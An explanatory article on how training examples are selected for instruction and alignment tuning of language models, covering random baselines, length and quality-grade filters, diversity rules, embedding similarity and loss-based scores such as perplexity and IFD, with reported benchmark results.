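# Selecting training data for instruction and alignment tuning: simple sampling rules and gradient-based methods

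## What does selecting fine-tuning data involve?

Selecting fine-tuning data means choosing which examples a language model trains on when its developers adapt it to follow instructions, do a particular job or behave safely. Developers usually have far more examples than they need. Public instruction collections contain millions of examples, many repetitive and some wrong, and training on all of them costs money and can make the model worse. Selection methods range from random sampling to calculating how each example would change the model.

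### From next-word prediction to following instructions

Developers first pretrain a large language model on vast amounts of text, adjusting it to predict each word from the words before it. This simple task also teaches the model a good deal about other subjects. For example, *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) points out that a model has to learn some mathematics to complete "The square root of 4 is".

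The resulting base model continues text, but doesn't necessarily do what someone asks. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) give an example from early work with GPT, in which the model responded to the prompt "Translate to French: The small dog" with "The small dog crossed the road." Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) corrects this by continuing the training on prompts paired with the responses the model should give. For example, the prompt above might be paired with "Le petit chien". When the prompts cover many kinds of task, this is called instruction tuning. A further stage, preference alignment, uses judgements about which of several responses is better.

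Training needs a measure of error, the loss. The model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) of the correct response, given everything before it, and the loss is the average negative logarithm of those probabilities:

L = −(1/T) × Σ log p(token t | all earlier tokens), for a response of T tokens

Suppose the model gives "Le" a probability of 0.5, "petit" 0.25 and "chien" 0.5. The three terms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.69, so the loss, which is their average, is 0.92. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. *The Craft of Post-Training* (No Starch Press) gives the example of a loss falling from 2.3 to 1.8, which means that the typical probability of a correct token rose from about 10% to about 17%. In fine-tuning, the prompt's tokens only supply context and do not count towards the loss, as *Unleashing the Power of Data Tsunami*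 (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2024) explains.

The gradient of an example is a list of numbers, one for each adjustable parameter of the model, showing how the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. For Llama 2 7B, which many selection experiments use, the list has about seven billion entries. A training step averages the gradients of a batch of examples and moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. An example affects the model only through its gradients, so some methods use them to estimate how useful the example is for training.

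### The problem and its size

Selection keeps some examples and discards the rest, without rewriting the ones it keeps or giving some more weight than others. In the scheme described in *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (Xu, Hao and colleagues, 2026), every retained example is equally likely to appear in training, and the other examples have zero probability of appearing.

Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, state the problem this way. Let D be the candidate pool, the full collection of prompt-response pairs, and let B be the budget, the number of pairs allowed. For any subset S of D, let θ(S) be the model that results from training on S, and let ℓ(θ(S); z) be its loss on an example z. The best subset is

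S* = arg min E[ ℓ(θ(S); z) ], over all S ⊆ D with |S| = B,

where the expectation E runs over examples z of the target task. In words: of all subsets of the allowed size, find the one whose trained model has the lowest average loss on the task that matters.

Finding the best subset by testing every possible one is infeasible. A pool of 100 examples, tiny by current standards, contains about 17 trillion subsets of size 10. If training and testing a model took one second, trying them all would take about 550,000 years. A common experimental setting is to choose 10,000 examples from 200,000, and the number of ways to do that has more than 17,000 digits. Real projects are larger still. In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) put the instruction datasets in practical use at 300,000 to several million examples, and they selected from pools of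 up to 5.8 million.

The second difficulty with the formula is that the expectation covers examples the developers have not seen. They instead use a query set, typically tens to hundreds of examples of the target task with correct responses. They aim for a low average loss on the query set, in the hope that the rest of the task resembles it. A developer who wants a generally useful model can include examples of many tasks in the query set, or do without one and judge the candidates by some general standard.

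The query set makes the goal measurable, but there are still too many possible subsets to compare. Most methods therefore score each example separately and take the best until the budget runs out. Yin and Rush (2024), in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection*, explain that this shortcut usually assumes that the query examples come from the same distribution as the final test, and that adding training data never lowers performance but helps less the more the set already contains. Even under these assumptions, ranking the examples only once is a simplification. If an example's value depends on what is already in the set, a careful selector would rescore the remaining candidates after every pick. A single ranking can put two nearly identical examples at the top, although the second adds almost nothing.

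Loss is also an imperfect measure of what developers want, which is correct answers. Nayak and colleagues found cases in which a subset with a higher loss on the query set gave better test results.

### Three aims under one name

Papers use "data selection" for at least three different goals.

One goal of selection is to get about the same model as the full pool would give, using less compute. Researchers call a subset that can stand in for the whole pool a coreset. For this goal, a subset succeeds if training on it comes close to full-data training, and a small loss of quality may be acceptable.

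Selection can also serve to clean the data. *Take the Essence and Discard the Dross* (Liu, Ke and colleagues, 2024) defines selection for fine-tuning as choosing a subset in the hope that a model trained on it will outperform one trained on everything, which is only possible if some of the data do harm. Its example is a prompt that gives a street address in San Francisco and asks for the zip code, paired with a response that begins "As an AI assistant". A model trained on enough pairs like that learns to deflect ordinary questions. *A Survey on Data Selection for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a well-known attempt at cleaning called AlpaGasus. ChatGPT graded every example in an instruction dataset, the researchers dropped those that scored below a threshold, and the model trained on the rest surpassed one trained on the full set.

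The last is targeting, which means using a query set to choose data for one named skill. This can exclude high-quality examples. Someone training a model for arithmetic would drop even a correct and elegant poem, because it doesn't help with that skill.

Confusing these goals matters because an assumption that suits one can rule out another. The argument for scoring examples one by one assumes that more data never hurts, which would mean there are no harmful examples to remove. Yin and Rush go further in their model of the trade-off between compute and performance, in which every method eventually reaches the full-data result and none exceeds it. That is reasonable for a study of saving compute, but it rules out a subset that beats the full pool, which is what Liu and colleagues want. Targeted selection also needs a comparison with the base model before any fine-tuning, which the other goals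 don't require. Nayak and colleagues complain that papers on targeted selection often omit this comparison, so readers can't tell whether the chosen data taught the model anything.

### Informative and non-informative sampling

The methods also differ in the information they use. Non-informative sampling selects examples at random or by properties of the text, such as length, topic or apparent quality, without estimating what the model would learn from them. Informative sampling selects examples using a signal from a model's loss or gradients on each one. This model, called the selection model, is often smaller than the one developers finally train and takes less compute to run.

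Neither term is standard. Qin and colleagues describe the goal as finding the "most informative subset", whatever the method. Khera, Ghosh and Dutta (2024), in *Efficient Alignment of Large Language Models via Data Sampling*, call their method Information Sampling, but it uses neither loss nor gradients. It turns each example into an embedding (a vector that represents the text), fits a statistical distribution to those vectors and keeps the examples that contribute most to the distribution's entropy. By the definitions above, that is non-informative sampling. The closest match in the recent literature is Xu and colleagues' distinction between fixed, "model-independent" proxies for an example's value and "model-aware" estimates from losses, gradients or the curvature of the loss. *Entropy Law* (2024) divides the field differently, into heuristic and model-based methods. It counts grading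 by ChatGPT as model-based, although the grade depends on the text and not on what the model being trained has yet to learn.

Surveys mostly sort by other criteria. Qin and colleagues use three:

- Quality is the intrinsic value of an example: a clear and accurate instruction with a correct, coherent and relevant response.
- Diversity belongs to the set as a whole. A diverse set covers many subjects and kinds of task and has few near-duplicates.
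- Importance is the effect of an example on the model's performance, which depends on how hard the instruction is, how capable the model already is and how large the chosen set will be.

Importance is the closest match to informative sampling, but only a loose one. *Disentangling the Roles of Representation and Selection in Data Pruning* (2025) reviews several methods, including S2L, which uses loss to select a diverse set of examples. S2L records how the loss on each example changes while a reference model trains, groups examples with similar records, and picks from every group. The categories are also not settled. In *Data Optimization for LLMs*, Wu (2026) finds no agreed definition of data quality; some authors count diversity as part of it, while others treat the two separately. Wu prefers four main dimensions: quality, difficulty, diversity and redundancy.

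Other surveys classify methods by where the score comes from. Wang and colleagues distinguish formulas built from simple indicators, trainable language models, powerful external models such as ChatGPT, and small models. Liu and colleagues distinguish methods that use information internal to the dataset from those that use external information. Their internal group includes a score that compares the loss on a response with and without its instruction, while their external group includes both ChatGPT's grades and LESS, a method that compares gradients. This division therefore doesn't show whether a method takes account of what the model would learn.

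The table arranges the main families of methods by the information they use. It gives the compute needed to score one candidate, measured in forward passes. A forward pass runs the example once through the selection model to get its predictions. The figures for text rules, encoders, loss and gradients follow Yin and Rush. A gradient takes about three units because it also needs a backward pass, which uses roughly twice as much compute as a forward pass.

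| Family | What the score reads | Cost in forward passes | Kind of sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | Nothing | 0 | Non-informative |
| Text rules and word overlap | Length, vocabulary, shared terms | About 0 | Non-informative |
| Grades from another language model | The text, judged against a written standard | One call to the grader | Non-informative |
| Similarity from a separate encoder | The text as a vector | Far below 1 | Non-informative |
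| Similarity from the model's hidden states | The model's internal vectors for the text | About 1 | Borderline |
| Loss or perplexity | How poorly the model predicts the text | About 1 | Informative |
| Gradient similarity | How training on the example would move the model | About 3 | Informative |

Perplexity, in the second-last row, is the loss in another form: the exponential of the average loss per token.

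Hidden states, the vectors a model computes between its input and its prediction, are hard to classify as informative or non-informative. In their RDS+ method, Ivison and colleagues run each candidate through the model they plan to train, average the last layer's vectors with weights that depend on position, and compare the result with the same average for each query example. A different model would give a different ranking, which is a reason to call the method informative. Xu and colleagues do group activations with losses, because both can be read from a forward pass. But the comparison doesn't estimate the model's error. Even if the model already predicted a candidate's response perfectly, the candidate's hidden states would match the query's just as closely. By the definitions above, RDS+ is therefore non-informative, even though it depends on the model. Nayak and colleagues make the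 same division in their experiments, grouping hidden states with separate encoders and apart from gradients.

### Why random selection is the baseline

*Online Data Selection Is Implicit Alignment* (2026) calls random selection "the reference condition", and nearly every careful comparison includes it. Fine-tuning on 10,000 examples may improve a base model however they were chosen, so only a comparison with a random subset of the same size, from the same pool, can separate the effect of the selection from the effect of the training. Random selection also takes almost no compute and keeps the pool's mixture of subjects roughly intact, so a method that reads every candidate has to improve results enough to justify the extra compute.

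Random selection is harder to beat than it sounds. Khera and colleagues cite a comparison from computer vision in which only 3 of 15 selection methods beat it, and Ivison and colleagues report that many recent methods for selecting instruction data do worse than random selection on large pools. *LESSER* (2026), a paper on gradient-based selection, helps to explain why. It measures the cosine between the average gradients of two random batches of 128 examples, which is 1 when the gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The median over 20 pairings of model and task was 0.81. Random batches therefore move the parameters in largely the same direction, and selection can only alter the part of the gradient that they don't share.

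Batches can be this similar even when the individual examples are not, because averaging cancels what is peculiar to each example and leaves what they share. If the examples are independent draws, a rough calculation shows that a cosine of 0.81 between batches of 128 corresponds to only about 0.03 between two individual examples. Selection may still be useful, since the part that differs between batches may be the part that matters for a given task.

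Random selection can mean different things. Ivison and colleagues tested a plain draw from the pool and a balanced draw that takes equal numbers from each source dataset, which matters when two sources make up most of the pool. With 10,000 examples from a pool of 200,000, the balanced draw scored 33.2 on AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended chat, and the plain draw scored 18.4. Over all seven tasks, they averaged 42.2 and 40.9 respectively. Selection by similarity under GTR, a small off-the-shelf encoder, averaged 42.1, which is higher than the plain draw and slightly lower than the balanced one.

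## How do cheap quality and diversity rules choose examples?

Of the ways to improve on a uniform random draw, deciding in advance how much each source should contribute takes the least compute. In a uniform draw, the largest source dominates. Ivison and colleagues assembled a pool of 5.8 million examples, of which 4.1 million come from the Open Orca collection and 1,030 from LIMA, a small hand-curated set. A uniform draw of 10,000 would contain about 7,070 examples from Open Orca and two from LIMA.

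With balanced sampling, if one source runs out, the others share the rest of its quota. This pool has twelve sources, one with only 14 examples, so in a balanced draw of 10,000 the other eleven would supply about 908 each, which is most of LIMA but a small fraction of Open Orca. The method requires just a source label on each example, but it makes sense only if the sources differ in kind and deserve equal space. A source full of errors gets the same share as an excellent one. Balancing can also lower other scores. In the 200,000-example test where it greatly raised the chat score, the score on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, fell from 83.5 to 80.6.

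Deduplication takes almost as little compute. In its simplest form, which Ivison and colleagues used, it removes only word-for-word copies, so it misses duplicates that differ by a single comma. It can also remove intentional repetition. The published training mixture for Tülu 2, an open instruction-tuned model, has 140 examples in a category labelled "Hardcoded", and only 14 remain after deduplication. For its successor, Tülu 3, 24 of 240 remain. The reduction by a factor of exactly ten in both cases suggests that the developers repeated these examples on purpose, so that the model would learn them firmly.

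### Keeping the longest responses

Another rule keeps the examples with the longest responses, measured in tokens. Two papers tested it on Alpaca, a set of 52,002 instructions with responses from OpenAI's text-davinci-003. *Rethinking Data Selection for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Shen, 2024) argued that an example stating that Paris is the capital of France is useless, because the base model has already learned it. The paper argued that the model still needs to learn how to write a helpful answer, and that long responses show more of this. *Long Is More for Alignment* (Zhao et al., 2024) added that long responses are harder to memorise, which pushes the model to learn their style.

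Both papers trained Llama 2 7B on the 1,000 longest responses and had GPT-4 compare the resulting model's answers with those of other models. In Zhao and colleagues' test, it beat a model trained on LIMA in 46.3% of comparisons and lost in 28.3%. Shen used a winning score, (wins − losses) / comparisons + 1, which is 1 at parity and 2 if a model wins every time. The model trained on the longest 1,000 scored 1.45 against one trained on the full dataset and 1.46 against one trained on a random 1,000. A model trained on the shortest 1,000 scored 0.15 against the full-dataset model.

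AI judges tend to favour long answers, though, and a model that learns from long responses writes long answers. It could win these comparisons without being any better. Zhao and colleagues checked this in several ways:

- They prevented two rival models from ending an answer before the 150th token, which made the answers about equally long. GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2 still preferred the model trained on long responses. This is a weak test, since a model that has finished its answer and has to keep writing will probably ramble.
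- With Mistral 7B they adjusted length through the prompt, which is more natural. The model trained on long responses averaged 184 tokens and the full-Alpaca model 197, and the judges again preferred the former.
- They doubled the limit on output length for their best model, whose training examples ChatGPT had also polished. Its average answer grew from 1,801 to 2,478 tokens, but its win rate went from 7.88% to 7.83%.
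- They collected 425 human judgements, telling people to ignore length. The model trained on long responses won 71.0% against the full-Alpaca model.

The human result is the most convincing, although it compares the rule with training on the full dataset, not with another way of choosing 1,000 examples. Shen read GPT-4's explanations for 50 of the wins. In four, the winning answer was worse. In 33, both answers met the request about equally well and GPT-4 chose the more detailed one, which Shen also found more helpful. So the result isn't just judge bias, but much of the advantage is extra detail, which some users don't want.

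Tests with fixed answers don't need a judge, but their results conflict on whether choosing the longest responses beats choosing at random. On seven such benchmarks, models trained on Shen's thousand longest examples averaged 49.9, compared with 47.9 for a random thousand and 46.2 for the full dataset. But when Shu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection*, chose 70,000 examples from a pool of two million, the longest responses averaged 74.2 and random ones 82.6. On BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, the scores were 57.7 and 78.4.

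Differences between the pools probably explain much of this. Alpaca's responses are mostly short. Even its thousand longest are on average less than half the length of LIMA's, so the rule mainly picks out complete responses. In a modern pool, where full answers are normal, the longest few percent are more likely to be oddities. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?*, saw a milder version of this pattern on MT-Bench, a test on which GPT-4 scores replies from 1 to 10. Compared with random selection, choosing long responses raised the score from 4.93 to 5.65 in a poor pool, but only from 5.84 to 5.94 in a better one.

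Selecting the longest responses also narrows the subject matter. Shen found that the main verb was "write", "generate", "create" or "compose" in 70% of the instructions behind Alpaca's longest responses. The rule excludes short answers to arithmetic problems, even when they are correct.

### Grades from a stronger model

Selecting examples by length produces a very different set from selecting them by quality grade. When Zhao and colleagues had ChatGPT grade Alpaca's longest responses, most received only 3.5 out of 5.

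The best-known example is *AlpaGasus* (Chen, Li and colleagues, July 2023), which had ChatGPT rate the accuracy of the response in each of Alpaca's 52,002 examples from 0 to 5, giving the score before an explanation. It kept the 9,229 examples that scored at least 4.5 and used them to train LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. GPT-4 preferred these models' answers to those of models trained on all of Alpaca, and to those of models trained on 9,000 random examples. Three people compared the larger models' answers to 160 prompts, and the model trained on filtered data won 63, tied 64 and lost 33. Filtering cut the smaller model's training time from 80 minutes to 14.

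A looser threshold of 4.0 kept about 39,000 examples, and the model trained on them performed about as well as one trained on all of Alpaca, so most of the benefit came from the stricter threshold. The filtered 7-billion-parameter model scored lower than the full-data model on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge across many subjects (38.8 versus 40.9).

Grading treats a good training set as a collection of individually good examples, and it has no safeguard against removing too much of a topic that the grader scores strictly. The filter removed 82% of the overall pool but 88% of the programming examples, leaving 85 of 718. A proportional cut would have left about 127. Chen and colleagues found no improvement in coding and blamed this imbalance.

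The grades are also coarse. ChatGPT used steps of half a point, and Claude 2, which Chen and colleagues tried as an alternative, used whole points. Thousands of examples therefore tie, and the grades give no way to choose among them when the budget is small. On other pools, the method's results are mixed. Shen found that it beat random selection on WizardLM, a set of instructions that ChatGPT had made more complex (a winning score of 1.09). On Dolly, which people wrote, it won with 3,000 examples (1.16) but narrowly lost with 1,000 (0.98). Liu and colleagues, who could afford to grade only 50,000 examples from each of their two mixed pools, got MT-Bench scores of 5.61 and 4.44, below the 5.84 and 4.93 from random selection.

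Liu and colleagues' own method, DEITA (December 2023), gets finer grades by having ChatGPT compare versions of the same example. It works as follows:

1. Take 2,000 Alpaca examples. ChatGPT rewrites each instruction five times, making it more complex each time by adding constraints or reasoning steps.
2. Show ChatGPT all six versions in one prompt and have it rank and score them. Side by side, small differences are easier to grade.
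3. Train a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to predict these scores. It can then rate the complexity c of any instruction without further calls to ChatGPT.
4. Repeat the process with responses, which ChatGPT rewrites to be more helpful and detailed, to get a second model that rates quality q.
5. Sort the pool by s = q × c, so that an example needs both to rank high.
6. Go down the list, adding an example only if it isn't too similar to any already chosen, and stop when the budget runs out.

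For the last step, a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model turns each example into a vector, and the selector compares the candidate with its nearest neighbour in the chosen set. The published rule accepts the candidate if the "cosine distance" d between them is below 0.9. Taken literally, this would admit near-copies and reject novel examples, so the rule makes sense only if d is the cosine similarity.

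LLaMA 13B scored 6.46 on MT-Bench when trained on 6,000 examples that DEITA chose from a pool of 300,000, compared with 5.84 for 6,000 random examples. Choosing by complexity alone gave 6.27, and by quality alone 6.19. DEITA matched the full pool with only 3,000 examples, and beyond a certain size, adding more of its choices lowered the score.

These results raise the same concern as those for the length rule, because one OpenAI model set the standard for selecting examples and another judged the outcome. On four benchmarks with fixed answers, LLaMA 13B scored 4.1 points higher on average when trained on 10,000 DEITA examples than on 10,000 random ones. With Llama 2 13B the advantage was 1.4 points. Nearly all of it came from TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to common misconceptions, and two of the other three scores were lower than with random selection. DEITA also needs more compute than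 most of the simple rules, because two 7-billion-parameter models have to process every candidate.

### Covering many topics

DEITA's filter prevents repetition but doesn't ensure that the set covers anything in particular. Diversity-based methods try to ensure coverage, which requires some description of what each example is about.

*#InsTag* (Lu, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) uses topic tags, which ChatGPT produced by labeling the intentions in each instruction without a list to choose from. This produced more than 100,000 tags, many of them variants such as "information_retrieval" and "information retrieve". Dropping tags that appeared fewer than 20 times left 8,541. Merging spelling variants and then tags with similar meanings reduced the total to 6,587, and a last step joined tags that almost always occur together. GPT-4 judged all the tags correct for 96.1% of a sample of instructions.

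Tags supply two measures. The diversity of a dataset is the share of all tags that it covers, and its complexity is the average number of tags per instruction. To select examples, Lu and colleagues favoured instructions with many tags while keeping the set diverse. The diversity rule, as Liu and colleagues write it, admits an example x to the chosen set S if

|T(S) ∪ T(x)| > |T(S)|,

where T stands for the tags. In words, x has to bring at least one new tag. If S already covers "python" and "sorting", an example with the tags "python" and "error handling" gets in, while another sorting problem in Python doesn't, however different it is. One example is enough to cover a tag, so a broad subject with thousands of varied examples counts for no more than a narrow one. The tags also describe only the instruction, and a wrong answer gets the same tags as a right one.

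Lu and colleagues fine-tuned 13-billion-parameter LLaMA and Llama 2 models on 6,000 selected examples and got MT-Bench scores of 6.44 and 6.55, respectively. Liu and colleagues repeated the LLaMA experiment with the smaller tagging model that Lu's team had released and got 6.09, which was still higher than the score with random selection.

Clustering needs no tags, because an encoder turns each example into a vector and an algorithm such as k-means groups the vectors. K-means starts with k centres, assigns every vector to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats the last two steps until little changes. Shen made 100 clusters from Alpaca's instructions and drew equally from each. With 1,000 examples, this selection did worse than a random 1,000 (a winning score of 0.89), and with 9,000 it did slightly better (1.04). Drawing equally takes as many examples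 from a small cluster of strange instructions as from a large cluster of ordinary ones, which may matter more when fewer examples are selected.

k-center selection pursues coverage more strictly. It looks for the k examples that leave no member of the pool far from a chosen one:

S* = arg min over |S| = k of [ max over x in D of ( min over s in S of d(x, s) ) ]

Here D is the pool and d(x, s) is the distance between two vectors. The inner minimum is the distance from x to its nearest chosen example, and the maximum picks out the x for which this distance is largest. Solving this exactly is too slow for large pools, so a greedy version starts with any example and repeatedly adds the one farthest from the chosen set.

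Five examples lie at points in a plane. A (0, 0) and B (0, 1) are cooking questions, C (4, 0) and D (4, 1) are geography questions, and E (2, 10) is a string of corrupted characters. The selection starts with A.

| Point | Distance to A | Distance to the nearer of A and E |
|---|---|---|
| B | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| C | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| D | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| E | 10.2 | chosen |

E is farthest from A, so it is chosen second, and D is chosen third. With a budget of three, every example is within a distance of 1 of a chosen one. With a budget of two, the set contains one cooking question and one piece of garbage, and nothing on geography.

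An exact k-center solution would also include E, so the greedy shortcut doesn't cause this problem. Any pair that includes E leaves every point within 4.1 of a chosen example, while any pair without it leaves E at least 9.2 away. k-center minimises the largest such distance, which a single stray point can determine. k-means would also put E in its own cluster here, but it minimises the sum of squared distances over the whole pool. Among 52,000 examples, one stray point adds little to that sum but still affects k-center just as much. Shen tried the greedy k-center rule on Alpaca and found that it did worse than k-means.

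Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MIG* (a different team from the one behind AlpaGasus), combined tags, quality and coverage in a single score. Each example has a quality score and a set of labels, and it adds its quality to the total of every label it carries. Some of that also flows to labels with similar meanings, so that a set full of "fiction write" examples counts as partly covering "story write". The value of the dataset is then

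E(S) = Σ over labels of φ(total for that label),

where φ rises ever more slowly. At each step the selector adds the example that raises E the most.

Suppose φ is the square root, the total for "algebra" is 9 and the total for "poetry" is 1. An algebra example of quality 4 adds √13 − √9 = 0.61. A poetry example of quality 3 adds √4 − √1 = 1.00, so the selector picks the poetry example despite its lower quality. Poetry's advantage shrinks as the selector adds more poetry examples. Unlike InsTag's rule, this rule gives some value to a second and third example on a topic. Unlike k-center, it doesn't favor a low-quality example just because it is far from the others.

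Chen and colleagues compared several methods for choosing 50,000 examples from the 939,000 in Tülu 3's training mixture. One method, CaR, takes high-quality examples from each cluster. Another, QDIT, adds a quality score to a measure of how well the chosen examples represent the whole pool. The figures give equal weight to the average of six tests of knowledge and skill and the average of three tests that use an AI judge.

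| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B v0.3 | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 51.8 | 48.5 | 57.3 |
| InsTag | 51.2 | 49.9 | 58.5 |
| DEITA | 52.8 | 47.7 | 58.1 |
| CaR | 53.1 | 46.6 | 58.4 |
| QDIT | 53.1 | 48.8 | 58.5 |
| MIG | 55.3 | 51.7 | 59.8 |
| Full pool | 53.6 | not given | 57.7 |

MIG scores highest with all three base models, while none of the older methods beats random selection by 1.5 points or more with any of them. DEITA and CaR do worse than random selection on Mistral, mainly because they score only 11.6 and 9.2 on HumanEval, a programming test, against 42.1 for random selection. With Llama, however, MIG's lead over the full pool comes entirely from the tests with an AI judge, and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, MIG scored 72.0 and the full pool 83.4.

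Mistakes in the labels also affect which examples the method chooses. In Chen and colleagues' illustration, a request for a Pokémon story in which Pikachu has trouble breathing carries the tags "story write" and "medical advice". Choosing it would make the method slightly less likely to choose real medical examples.

*Clustering-Based Balanced Sampling and Allocation with Data Parallelism for High-Performance Fine-Tuning* (Kim, Nam and colleagues, September 2026) uses clusters to speed up training on several processors. Its method, CluSTER, makes one cluster per processor, cuts every cluster to the size of the smallest, and then weights the clusters during training to restore their original importance. If 1,000 examples fall into clusters of 350, 300, 250 and 100, each cluster keeps 100 examples, and the weights are 1.4, 1.2, 1.0 and 0.4. The largest cluster thus keeps its original influence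 with less than a third of its examples.

Within each cluster, CluSTER keeps the examples farthest from the centre, because their gradients differ most from one another. Like k-center, it can therefore select corrupted examples, which also tend to lie far from the centre. Kim and colleagues report up to 69.6% less training time with almost no loss of accuracy on code and medical instructions. CluSTER is a form of informative sampling as well as a diversity rule, because the vectors it clusters combine hidden states with how poorly the model predicts each token.

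### Similarity to a query set

All the rules so far are meant to produce a generally good set. With a query set, the selector can instead choose examples that resemble the target task.

The oldest way to measure resemblance is to match words. BM25, a standard formula from search engines, scores a candidate x against a query q as

Σ over words t in q of rarity(t) × f(k₁ + 1) / [ f + k₁(1 − b + b × length of x / average length) ],

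where f is the number of times t occurs in x. Rare words count for more, and long candidates get a discount because they contain more words by chance. The constants k₁ and b are often 1.2 and 0.75. For a candidate of average length, one occurrence then multiplies the word's rarity by 1, two by about 1.4, and no number of repetitions by more than 2.2.

BM25 runs quickly on an ordinary processor, but it matches words by spelling, not meaning. It misses the similarity between "What is 15% of 80?" and "A shop takes fifteen percent off an eighty-dollar coat", which call for nearly the same calculation but share no informative words. It also matches a question about pythons in the wild with one about Python code.

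Sentence embeddings solve much of this problem. An encoder trained to place related texts close together turns the query and the candidate into vectors, and the score is the cosine between them. It's hard to know in advance which encoder to use. Ivison and colleagues tested NV-Embed-v2, which then topped a leaderboard for embedding models, and the much smaller GTR. On the 200,000-example pool, NV-Embed was slightly better, averaging 42.7 to GTR's 42.1, but on the full pool GTR led by 46.4 to 41.6. Similarity also doesn't measure correctness, so a wrong solution to an algebra problem scores about as high against an algebra query as a right one.

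RDS+, which did best among the methods Ivison and colleagues compared, averages a language model's last-layer hidden states, h, over the prompt and response, with weights that grow along the text:

embedding = Σ wᵢhᵢ, with wᵢ = i / (1 + 2 + … + L), for a text of L tokens

For four tokens, the weights are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. In a long text, the second half gets about three quarters of the total weight. Later tokens get more weight because such models process text in one direction, so the hidden state at the first token reflects only that token, while later ones can reflect everything before them.

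Weighting the tokens in RDS+ helps only a little. In the 200,000-example test, it averaged 46.4, compared with 45.8 for averaging all tokens equally and 45.4 for using only the last token. The choice of input text matters more. RDS+ scored 45.1 with only the response and 43.2 with only the prompt. It is odd that the response did better, because for multiple-choice questions it may be a single letter. To select data, RDS+ cycles through the query examples, adding the best remaining match for each in turn.

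The hidden states can come from a different model than the one developers will train. Ivison and colleagues tried eight selection models with eight models to train, and Llama 2 7B was the best selector, with an average score of 63.0. Qwen2.5 1.5B, with about a fifth of the parameters, reached 61.9. This supports treating RDS+ as non-informative sampling.

Shu and colleagues argued in February 2026 that such vectors contain a lot of redundancy. They replaced every number in the candidates' vectors with 1 or −1 according to its sign, and training on the data selected this way gave 87.7% on GSM8K, compared with 87.6% using the original vectors. Their method, CRDS, is designed to make better use of the vector space and has two versions.

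CRDS-R takes the hidden states of the last 18 layers, multiplies each by its own random matrix to shrink it to an eighteenth of its length, and joins the results into a vector of the original size. Random projections roughly preserve the angles between vectors, so the joined vector keeps some information from each of the 18 layers.

CRDS-W uses only the last layer but applies a standard correction called whitening. Language models' vectors tend to share a large common component, which makes them all look similar. For example, (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98. Subtracting their average, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions. Whitening subtracts the pool's average from every vector, then rotates and rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in every direction. Shu and colleagues estimated the transformation from 500,000 examples and kept 512 or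 1,024 of the original 4,096 dimensions.

When 70,000 examples were selected from two million, CRDS-W averaged 84.0 on four benchmarks, CRDS-R 83.3, and RDS+ and random selection both 82.6. Training on all the examples gave 83.3. CRDS-W's gain is modest, and two choices in the experiment may have inflated it. Shu and colleagues reported CRDS-W's results for whichever number of dimensions scored better. They also describe using the test questions themselves as query examples, whereas Ivison and colleagues used separate ones. A developer who doesn't have the test questions in advance should expect a smaller gain, although RDS+ also used them and only matched random selection.

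## What does the model's own loss add?

Unlike a quality grade or a topic tag, the loss depends on what the model already knows as well as on the text. Computing it takes only a forward pass. Selectors often use the exponential of the loss, called perplexity. The French translation with a loss of 0.92 has a perplexity of about 2.5, so the model's average uncertainty at each token was equivalent to a choice among 2.5 equally likely tokens.

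### High, low or middling perplexity

If the model already gives every token of a response a probability near 1, the loss and its gradient are close to zero. Training on that example barely changes the model, which is the usual argument for dropping the examples with the lowest loss.

A high loss may mean that the model has something to learn from an example, or that the example is just noise. Corrupted characters, wrong answers and random serial numbers are all hard to predict, and they tend to produce large gradients, so a few of them can seriously harm training. A short response can also have a high average loss because of one surprising word, since it has few predictable words to offset it. Choosing examples with a mid-range loss is a compromise, because they are hard enough to teach the model something but predictable enough that they are probably sound. This range has no natural boundaries,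 though, so a developer has to set them again for each data pool and model.

Perplexity selection has done poorly in tests. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Superfiltering*, used GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, to choose 5% of Alpaca (about 2,600 examples) by perplexity, and trained Llama 2 7B on them. GPT-4 compared the result with a model trained on all of Alpaca. The winning score, where 1 is parity, was 0.261, against 0.936 for a random 5%. Without ties, 0.261 would mean losing 87% of the comparisons. The paper doesn't state whether the chosen examples had the highest or lowest perplexity. Six months earlier, much the same team had trained LLaMA 7B on Alpaca's highest-loss examples in *From Quantity to Quality* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), and it did far worse than the full-data model. Neither paper tested examples from the middle of the range.

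### How much the question helps

An answer can have a high loss just because it contains rare names or unusual wording, whatever the question was. The 2023 paper introduced instruction-following difficulty (IFD) to correct for this:

IFD = loss on the answer given the question / loss on the answer alone

Suppose an answer has a loss of 2.0 on its own. If the question is "Put this sentence in the past tense", followed by the sentence, most of the answer's words are already in the question, and the loss might fall to 1.2. The IFD is then 1.2/2.0 = 0.6, which means the question helps the model predict the answer a lot. If the question is "Write a story", the loss might fall only to 1.9, and the IFD of 1.9/2.0 = 0.95 means the question hardly helps.

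The selector keeps the examples with the highest IFD scores, on the theory that the model hasn't yet learned to use such instructions. In Alpaca, the most common requests among the top 5% are to write or generate a story, and among the bottom 5% to rewrite or edit a sentence. Another explanation for this pattern is that a high IFD partly measures how open-ended a request is, because even a perfect writer couldn't predict which story the dataset contains.

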